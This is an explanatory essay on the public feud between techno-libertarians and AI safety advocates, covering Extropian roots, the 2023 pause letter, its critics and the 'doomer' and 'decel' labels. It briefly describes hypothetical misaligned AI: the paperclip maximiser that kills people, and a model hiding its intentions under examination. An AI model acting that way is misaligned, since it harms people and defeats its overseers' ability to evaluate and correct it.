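# Techno-libertarian charges that AI safety advocates became statists and enemies of progress, and the replies

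## The shared origins of techno-libertarians and AI safety advocates

Since 2023, people in and around the American technology industry have argued publicly over how far governments should control artificial intelligence. Techno-libertarians, who believe that technology and free markets do the most for human welfare and that the state mostly obstructs both, accuse AI safety advocates of having become enemies of progress. AI safety advocates work or campaign to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophe, and many now ask for laws. Techno-libertarians call them "statists", a libertarian term for people who look to government power for solutions. Many safety advocates reply that they like technology and markets as much as ever, and that AI is a special case.

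The two sides know each other well. Much of the early worry about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) arose in the 1990s and 2000s among technology enthusiasts who distrusted government. The best-known institute devoted to this risk had a libertarian co-founder and a libertarian early donor.

### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 to promote a strand of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. More's *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) used "extropy" to mean roughly a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, traced More's principle of "Spontaneous Order" to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. The principle holds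 that markets produce free and lively order, while the state drains it away. A reporter for The Observer (1995) also named Hayek and Rand, and noted that the Extropians expected an end to "the evils of big government and cellulite".

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede humans at the institute's first conference, held in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994.

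The institute also ran an email list, which is the best-documented link between the later camps. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a guide to the archive, names as notable members the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the cryptographers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later made existential risk an academic subject. Members also shared libertarian journalism. In December 1997, a subscriber's post, *WIRED 6.01/Technocracy R.I.P* (Williams, 1997), recommended an article by Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, who praised markets as "discovery processes" and complained of technocrats who trample local knowledge. *A double feature on the Extropians*, whose writer went back through the archive, describes repeated surprise at how much of today's discussion of AI and existential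 risk the members had anticipated.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who subscribed to the list, judged in *The Extropian Creed* that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish government totally or nearly so, and reported that their doctrine ruled out socialist members. He did not share the majority's view. In a July 1996 message headed *Re: The Extropian Principles*, Goertzel (1996) asked why people who admired self-organising systems made an exception of the state, which he argued had also emerged without being imposed from outside. A subscription to the list is therefore evidence of the company someone kept, but only weak evidence of their own politics. Yudkowsky's politics are better documented because he wrote about them himself.

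### Yudkowsky's early haste

Yudkowsky now argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but at first he wanted to speed its arrival. The Extropians called the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "the Singularity". In November 1996, in a message to their list titled *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) advertised a web page that offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

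Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that programmers build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent that.

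Yudkowsky treated government as an obstacle in the plan. He told his readers to be ready to oppose any attempt to regulate AI development, and to evade the rules if they passed. He suggested keeping backups in several countries, moving the project to Australia or even China if American law became too inconvenient, and going underground and using encryption if there was a complete ban. He looked to Silicon Valley millionaires for money.

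The plan's reasons are largely strategic, since any delay to AI gave nanotechnology time to arrive first. The distrust of regulation was older. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) remembered his father saying that under present-day rules the saddle industry would have had the car outlawed. He also remembered reading, at nine, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's replies to people who feared famine and nuclear power. He dates his first doubt to 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts were claiming that defence against hostile nanotechnology would be easy, though nobody could secure an ordinary computer network. He concluded that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. By his own account, he then kept the plan he already had and changed only the reason for it. The 1999 document contains the same argument, so his memory seems sound here.

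Yudkowsky (2001) then asked, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, whether an AI with human or greater ability would help or harm the world, and proposed design features to make it benevolent. He later decided that the plan to develop AI at full speed was a mistake.

He still distrusted government in 2011. In an essay that year for Cato Unbound, the online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, he called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a "government-distrusting minarchist", meaning someone who wants a state that does little beyond police, courts and defence. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduced him on a panel with *Reason*'s science columnist.

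He wrote that his libertarianism rested mainly on a factual belief that nine times in ten, somebody botches a bright policy idea or it has side effects nobody foresaw, and that it usually does more harm than good. He would not be a libertarian in a world where interventions worked. Someone who distrusts the state for this reason can make an exception when he thinks the alternative is worse, but people who believe state coercion is wrong in itself have far less room to do so and will probably see the exception as a defection.

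### Hanson's blog and Thiel's money

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he and Yudkowsky started a blog called *Overcoming Bias* in 2006. The blog led to LessWrong, the forum of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking. People who worried about AI gathered on the forum.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI. In their 2008 debate on the blog they shared, they discussed an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose costs would fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would need something on the order of the invention of the brain. He thought a self-improving AI might be that, and Hanson doubted it. The disagreement over how suddenly AI could become dangerous thus began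 between two former Extropians, fifteen years before the public fight.

Peter Thiel gave money to both techno-libertarian and AI safety causes. Cavanaugh (2011), who interviewed him for *Reason*, introduced him as a libertarian entrepreneur who had co-founded PayPal, invested early in Facebook and given to the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build self-governing communities at sea. He also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated in April 2026, shows $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, the largest sum under past contributors. The same circle also helped start the AI industry.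 According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, found its first investor, Thiel, at a conference linked to Yudkowsky.

Vitalik Buterin is another link of this kind, besides Thiel. The Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), on Silicon Valley's "apocalyptic libertarians", opens at a New York meeting about Ethereum, a decentralised computing network that Buterin invented as a teenager. He has since given MIRI $5.4 million.

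MIRI's biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, has a different background. It is the main funder in effective altruism and has given MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times Thiel's total. Effective altruism began around 2009 in Oxford, where its founders wanted to measure how many lives each donated dollar saved, and it took up malaria nets well before AI. Many AI safety advocates came to the field through effective altruism and were never libertarians, so the charge of having changed sides doesn't apply to them.

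Some outsiders think the similarities between the two camps matter more than their disagreement. The scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a chain of ideologies from transhumanism and extropianism to effective altruism and longtermism, as Prospect explained. They think both camps believe superintelligence will arrive soon and decide humanity's fate, and disagree only about how fast to develop it. This is a fair account of their shared origins, but it does not explain why a disagreement about speed became one about government.

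### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 1999, Yudkowsky feared one such risk, a nanotechnological war that might sterilise the Earth and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The standard example of failed alignment is the paperclip maximiser, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, whom it kills for their atoms rather than out of hatred. Bostrom made the example famous, but in Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, an account of a recent debate among Extropian veterans, both Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Anders Sandberg say they may have thought of it first.

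Permissionless innovation is the principle that new technology should be allowed unless harm is shown. The policy analyst Adam Thierer made the phrase the title of a 2014 book. The dispute over encryption exports illustrates the principle. The United States once treated cryptographic code as a munition, so programmers needed a licence to send it abroad. As The New Atlantis recounts, technologists campaigned for the right to share it across borders, which meant asking the government to stop requiring permission first.

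Under the precautionary principle, by contrast, an activity should be restricted until it is shown to be safe enough. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Max More called the principle "disastrous" in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives the usual argument for that view. Commenters had raised thalidomide, which deformed about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where regulators had held it back. Yudkowsky answered with an estimate that the longer American approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good drugs. He took the figures from a secondary source, and they leave out drugs that nobody developed because approval cost too much.

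The arithmetic depends on the harm having a limit. A bad drug injures some number of people, and then doctors stop prescribing it. *Read the Sequences* includes Yudkowsky's account of what he overlooked as a young man. He accepted that lives could be lost but assumed that the future could not. Once he gave up that assumption, he could still despise delay in medicine while wanting it for AI. His critics doubt that AI belongs in a separate category.

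### The libertarian policy bodies

Several of those critics work for free-market organisations, most of which long predate the dispute. The Cato Institute, in Washington, is the best-known libertarian think tank and covers almost every field of policy. The R Street Institute, also in Washington, tends to look for incremental reforms that legislators might pass. The Mercatus Center, at Hanson's university, publishes academic research on the costs of regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against federal rules and sometimes sues over them. The Abundance Institute started in 2024 and concentrates on emerging technologies. The magazine *Reason* publishes reporting and commentary from a libertarian standpoint.

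These bodies work mostly by persuasion. In April 2009, Cato Unbound's editors described Cato's usual business as patiently convincing voters, officials, judges and regulators, and admitted that it was "not as successful as we might like" (Cato Unbound 2009). In the same issue, Thiel instead sought an escape from politics altogether, through cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea (Cato Unbound 2009).

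Unlike the think tanks, venture capitalists have a direct financial stake. A firm such as Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in AI companies and can put far more money into an election than a policy institute spends on reports. The online accelerationist movement, called effective accelerationism or e/acc, started on Twitter in May 2022 among mostly pseudonymous users who wanted AI developed as fast as possible. It has followers and slogans rather than a think tank's staff and draft amendments. An R Street analyst may oppose a bill because of how it defines a developer, while an e/acc account may oppose the same bill because it would slow development at all.

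### Main events since March 2023

The New Atlantis and Prospect both covered the first year of the public dispute, and Xataka surveyed the camps in September 2026.

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sign a Center for AI Safety statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".
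- October 2023: The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report safety tests to the government.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models.
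- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
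- 2026: The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refuses to allow its AI in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons; a judge blocks much of the measure.
- September 2026: Xataka reports that a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $75 million to oppose AI regulation, against $20 million from Anthropic for the other side.

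## How libertarians and progress advocates received the March 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the letter became public. In this dispute, a pause means a temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. The institute wanted every key developer to join, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

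The halt covered only the training of larger models, so companies could go on selling GPT-4 and doing other research. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared, independently audited safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked policymakers for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large amounts of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

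The letter did not define "more powerful". Two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a threshold based on the total computation in a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of a model's power.

Libertarians had most reason to dislike the letter's sentence on the burden of proof. The institute wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This is the precautionary principle, the opposite of permissionless innovation. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, but he thought this standard came close to a ban in practice and compared it with the habits of American drug and nuclear regulators. He would have asked developers to show only that a new system could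 be contained and posed no existential risk. He also regretted that the institute had mixed the risk of extinction with worries about propaganda and lost jobs, which call for quite different remedies.

### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March, the day it became public, that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the signatories had understated the danger and asked for too little (Yudkowsky 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*).

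Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was needed to prevent large training runs.

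The letter proposed none of this. Its first step was a voluntary halt by a handful of companies. Critics still tended to answer the letter and Yudkowsky's proposal together. When Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, attacked the letter on his blog, Zvi complained that Cowen had treated a temporary pause as if it were permanent. The AI researcher Nora Belrose later listed the results she expected from a pause by Western governments. One was a temptation to go to war with countries that kept building, which she illustrated with Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence. She quoted him accurately, but the sentence was part of a proposal that the institute had not made.

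The critics had some grounds for their criticism. Nate Soares of MIRI signed the letter as a step in the right direction, though he preferred Yudkowsky's plan, and the letter's standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" gave no obvious end date. Zvi reported that Robin Hanson, who opposed the letter and saw little risk from AI, remarked that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety.

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found Yudkowsky's more extreme position more coherent than the letter. He had asked the letter's supporters why they wanted six months rather than six weeks or six years, how anyone would know when to resume, and whether their reasoning would have stopped the printing press. He thought Yudkowsky's followers could answer him. They held that six months is far too short, and that scaling is safe only when people understand their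 AIs well enough to explain mathematically why the AIs will do no harm. Aaronson disagreed with them, but the letter's signatories confused him more.

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. It accuses some accelerationists of fabricating a quotation in which he calls for "bombing datacenters", words he never used, and another about "nuking" them. He recalls that TIME gave him one day to write, but he thought he had been careful to say that a state might use force as a last resort to uphold a ban already in place. A later section covers his defence of lawful force.

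Yudkowsky is right about the wording and right that he never proposed a nuclear strike. That version probably came from his remark about accepting the risk of a nuclear exchange, which is different from proposing a strike. The claim that he would have governments bomb datacenters is more accurate, since he did propose an airstrike, but it leaves out that the target would be in a country defying a treaty.

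### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

Cowen published the best-known argument against stopping AI development on 27 March, two days before the institute released its letter, which was dated 22 March. An embargoed copy of the letter leaked onto social media early, so Cowen could conceivably have seen it, but he does not mention it, and his essay is better read as an answer to Yudkowsky and the general mood. Many people first read the essay in May, when The Free Press reprinted it as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped".

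In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) argues that most living Americans have always been safe under American dominance and have never experienced radical technological change, which AI is about to bring. He says nobody can predict where such a change leads. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw these effects at the start, but Cowen argues that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

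From this he concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He distrusts long chains of argument on the subject because destruction is so much easier to describe than how a society holds together, so people who keep arguing talk themselves into pessimism. At some point, he writes, one's "inner Hayekian" has to take over, a reference to Hayek's doubt that anyone can foresee or plan a complex order.

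Uncertainty alone does not support Cowen's policy conclusion, because a passenger who had no idea whether a plane could land would not board it. He argues that the old stability is ending anyway, so the only choice is whether the upheaval comes with the benefits of AI. He adds that Americans lead in AI, that waiting might bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and that countries which cannot make the United Nations work will not agree on a halt. He still favours alignment research and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

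Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many rationalist readers, attacked the first step of the argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduced it to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He also expected humanity to survive, putting the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent, but he objected that ignorance cannot justify a low estimate.

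He tried three ways to rescue Cowen's reasoning, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

- Inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the starting estimate should be close to zero. Alexander replied that one can choose another set of precedents. About a dozen times, he reckoned, a more intelligent species has arisen from an older one, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and each time the older one disappeared. Somebody has to argue for one comparison over the other.
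- Extinction is one possibility among a hundred, so it has a chance of about one in a hundred. But the aliens might be missionaries, scientists or traders, and nobody becomes safer by thinking of more things they might be. The scenarios are not equally likely or equally specific.
- Nobody has proved the danger, so it counts as nothing. Alexander recalled doctors who, early in the Covid pandemic, took the lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as a reason for calm.

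Alexander has the better argument here. A probability needs support whether it is high or low, and nobody can check a phrase like "distant possibility". His own rule, that a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance, is shakier, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, the same fault he had just found in counting scenarios. He also did not address the second step, so someone could accept his 33 per cent and still agree with Cowen that no workable halt exists.

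Cowen changed his argument slightly that spring. According to the summary in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he told the economist Russ Roberts that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk "far from certain". This argument rests on the view, which most libertarians already held, that people who want to give governments new powers must first meet a high standard of proof. It does not depend on extinction being improbable.

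### Enforcement, China and the regulators

Opponents also raised three objections that someone could hold while taking the danger quite seriously.

One objection was that nobody could enforce a pause. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, called the proposal "ill-advised" in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. In Zvi's summary, Ng thought the laboratories would never agree to a pause without government intervention, which would itself do harm. Zvi answered that at most four organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, and that training was the easiest stage to monitor because it takes so much money, expertise and specialised equipment. He also insisted that the first pause was voluntary, so critics had no reason to judge it as a law. Here he overlooked the letter's fallback, a government moratorium if the companies refused. He did concede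 that lasting government prohibitions would have very serious drawbacks and could entrench the leading firms.

Critics objected that rivals such as China would use the pause to catch up. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by developing a system they cannot control. The first reply is reasonable for a six-month pause but would not apply to a six-year one. The second persuades only people who already accept that such a system would escape control, and a government that doubted this would see the pause as an opportunity.

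Libertarians worried most about the power regulators would gain. According to Zvi, Cowen warned in his direct response to the letter that government programmes meant to be temporary often become permanent. Past pauses have had mixed results. The institute took its model from biologists, who stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on rules, and went back to work. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, pointed instead to Germany, which suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and eventually closed every plant.

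Barnett's reason for expecting AI to follow the German course was that the feared system would hide its intentions under examination, and nobody knows how to prove that a model is not doing so. If companies had to prove this before resuming, he doubted that they could do it in decades, let alone six months. He put the chance that society would impose indefinite restrictions lasting more than ten years at between 10 and 50 per cent. He also feared that a long pause would need something like a world police state, a charge covered in its own section below.

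Zvi accepted that regulations usually go wrong and stifle innovation, but thought slowing things down might for once be what people needed. He based his case on externalities, which are harms an activity imposes on people who did not agree to them. Many libertarian economists accept that governments may act on externalities, but they would still want to know how likely the harm is.

### The jump after a pause

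Belrose and Barnett's more technical objection was that a pause meant to make AI safer might make it more dangerous. While laboratories held off training larger models, chips and algorithms would keep improving, creating unused capacity that people in the field call an "overhang". When the pause ended, developers could use all of it at once, and AI would advance in one large step instead of through a series of slightly stronger models.

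Belrose thought that sudden jumps accounted for almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Engineers get complex systems right through trial and error. With gradual progress they can test each generation and use it to help check the next, but after a leap they may have only one try. Her objection relied on a premise Yudkowsky shared, that humanity might get only one try. She added that a pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and she thought their work had gone badly before large language models, when they had little to experiment on.

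The size of the jump after a pause depends on how long the pause lasts. Belrose noted that the GPU computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, but only about 15 per cent more after six months. Better algorithms may matter more. Barnett cited an estimate from computer vision, with wide uncertainty, that the computation needed for a given result halves roughly every nine months. If that rate held for language models and research continued at full speed, six months of progress in hardware and algorithms together would somewhat less than double the effective computing power a dollar buys.

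This arithmetic supports the main reply. Zvi considered the overhang a real concern for a long pause but too small to matter for the one in the letter, and pointed out that the alternative was a race at full speed. For a longer pause, governments could lift the limit in stages. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule, and observed that even a gradual release would bring faster growth than if nobody had paused. Barnett warned that the longer a pause lasted, the larger the jump would be when it ended, and the more reluctant governments would become to end it.

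Yudkowsky's plan avoids much of the problem because its cap falls as algorithms improve, leaving less unused capacity to release. This requires giving up on an early end to the pause, so the libertarian objection to permanent controls applies directly.

### The signatories and the aftermath

Career entrepreneurs were prominent among those who signed. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk of Tesla, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Chris Larsen. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn defended the letter on the BBC. Within days, the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives among the signatories, although pranksters had added some false names before it tightened its checks.

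It is hard to describe the people on the list as hostile to technology or commerce, although a career in business does not establish what someone thinks of the state. Zvi noticed that "some very libertarian-leaning people" were suddenly asking for regulation and audits, and thought this deserved more attention than it got. One critic with "ethicist" in her profile, by contrast, had dismissed the letter because libertarians had signed it.

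Others objected for reasons unrelated to free markets. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported complaints from four experts whose work the institute had cited, and noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google the day after the letter's release, and much criticism from everyone else. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Six months passed without any major laboratory halting work or any government imposing a moratorium, and AI companies went on to invest heavily in new infrastructure, according to Wikipedia's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Cowen's prediction that no agreement was available was correct for those six months. The predictions about China catching up and progress jumping remain untested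 because nobody paused.

The institute got attention from officials. In the same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global framework for AI ethics. Musk, the most famous signatory, later built a competitor to GPT-4 called Grok. Yudkowsky remarked with some bitterness that by 2026 Musk's company was training it in some of the largest datacenters in the world.

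## Where the labels "doomer" and "decel" came from

Opponents of the pause letter called its supporters "doomers" and "decels", both usually hostile terms. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, and a "decel", short for "decelerationist", is someone they accuse of wanting slower technological progress. "Doomer" had been in use for almost twenty years before critics applied it widely to AI, while "decel" came out of the accelerationist movement that began in 2022.

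### "Doomer" before AI

The word "doomer" was rare until 2005, when it caught on among people who discussed peak oil, the point at which world oil production would reach its maximum and begin to fall. On 23 February 2005, a member of a peak oil forum listed its best-known contributors and labeled them moderates, optimists or doomers. A doomer expected the decline to cause a severe depression and then mass starvation or collapse. Some members accepted the name cheerfully, and one titled a post "Being a happy doomer". Another wondered whether a culture that mocked doomers was helping to bring about the doom.

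In 2007, the energy writer Richard Heinberg contrasted doomers, who saw no hope of preserving modern civilisation in any recognisable form, with "techno-fixers", who believed conservation and new energy sources would get society through. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a man in his twenties who wore dark clothes, smoked and had given up on life. Journalists soon used the word for people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe.

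People who worried about AI already talked about "doom" among themselves. Their shorthand "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, apparently goes back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published soon after the pause letter, is an early example of "doomer" as a hostile label. It blamed a list of influential figures for bringing doomsday scenarios into respectable newspapers, and treated the six-month pause and Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide ban as stages of a single scare.

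The old sense of "doomer" fits Yudkowsky badly, because he expects the worst but asks governments for a treaty to prevent it. A writer for HumanProgress, a website about improving living standards, compared him with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted famines that never came. The writer called both men fatalists who leave people nothing to do but wait for death. Ehrlich's failure is a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it does not make Yudkowsky a fatalist, since a fatalist would not ask for a treaty.

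### Effective accelerationism

"Decel" has a shorter history and begins with effective accelerationism. According to The New Atlantis, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. Jezos also borrowed some of the altruists' vocabulary, explaining "effective" as finding the actions with the highest impact on the growth of civilisation.

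"Accelerationism" came from the British philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society. Blaze Media quoted a 2017 essay in which he saw no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it. Land also wrote of the human species disintegrating as AI improved. In July 2022, the pseudonymous founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out a more hopeful doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They credited Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and like him, they did not mind whether future minds were biological. But they wanted to spread consciousness to the stars, and thought machines would have to carry it there.

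They claimed to derive all this from physics, in roughly five steps:

1. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy. The founders concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this.
2. Living things make copies of themselves, and more copies use up more energy. Evolution is therefore a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence works on a shorter timescale, by helping living things find resources.
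3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to the ones most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself intelligent.
4. According to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members. Heavy regulation reduces variety in an economy and so slows its adaptation. Regulators also know too little about a complex economy to steer it.
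5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up technology, so that civilisation captures ever more energy.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with the same process run backwards. If a process produces an amount of entropy *S*, it is e^(*S*/*k*) times as likely as its reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself. The theorem does not compare one possible civilisation with another. Thermodynamics alone also does not determine how fast anything happens, which is important because the movement argues for speed.

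Émile Torres objected in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that England's theory is highly speculative and that England never extended it to companies or markets. Torres also pointed out that nobody can derive what people ought to do from what the universe tends to do. A reader commenting on the founders' post made the same point with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

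The fourth step does not depend on the physics. Hayek made the argument about what regulators cannot know, and the Extropians had their own version in "Spontaneous Order". Many supporters seem to want only this part. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told The Independent that e/acc was about solving present problems with more progress. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a "radical libertarian at heart", accepts the movement's libertarian slant but favors more moderate politics in practice. Not all supporters were libertarians, and in an informal Twitter poll they split about evenly between left and right.

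On 1 December 2023, the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had matched Jezos's voice to Verdon's. Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023) attacked her for publishing his legal name against his wishes, while Forbes argued that the public had an interest in knowing it. The identification revealed that the best-known advocate of faster AI had founded an AI hardware company, Extropic, and so stood to gain from faster AI development. This doesn't affect the merit of his arguments, but accelerationists often accuse AI companies of supporting regulation out of self-interest, and the same suspicion can apply to him.

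### "Decel" and the OpenAI board crisis

In their 2022 notes, the founders responded to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" but did not yet use either nickname. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at any task.) By October 2023, "decel" was common enough for the economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) to explain it in *Don't be a decel* as a derogatory word from the e/acc community.

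Torres thought "decel" was "presumably" also a play on "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", the name of an online subculture known for misogyny. A similar insult makes this more likely. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, records "safetycel", used for someone who puts safety first. "Decel" could simply be short for "decelerationist", but "safetycel" isn't short for anything, so whoever coined it probably took the ending from "incel".

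Both labels reached a much larger audience on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and many accelerationists assumed they had acted to slow AI down. Eight hours after the dismissal, the entrepreneur Christian Lewis called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". An Elon Musk fan account announced that the doomers had won. Verdon predicted that nobody would ever trust doomers again.

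The news site TechCrunch described the "decels" on 20 November, three days after the dismissal. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) listed "decel" and "e/acc" together on 29 July 2024 and illustrated "decel" with that TechCrunch passage. It defined a decel as someone who believes that new technologies are developing so quickly that they will probably cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow progress down. TechCrunch was more generous than most accelerationists, because it counted the pause letter's signatories among the decels but added that they still wanted to build new AI, only more carefully.

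The story that spread these words was probably wrong, or at least too simple. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds cites a person familiar with the board's thinking who said that existential risk had played little part and that the directors mainly feared Altman was concentrating power in his own hands and escaping their supervision. Someone close to the board had reasons to present it that way, but the account fits reports that employees had complained of dishonest behaviour by Altman. He denied trying to manipulate the board but admitted he had been "ham-fisted" with it.

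### One word for several positions

The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes two beliefs that can get someone called a doomer. The first is that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, which many AI researchers and heads of laboratories accept. The second, which Yudkowsky holds, is that extinction is highly probable. Scott Alexander, who estimates the risk at 33 per cent, fits the first description. Neither belief is enough to settle what governments should do.

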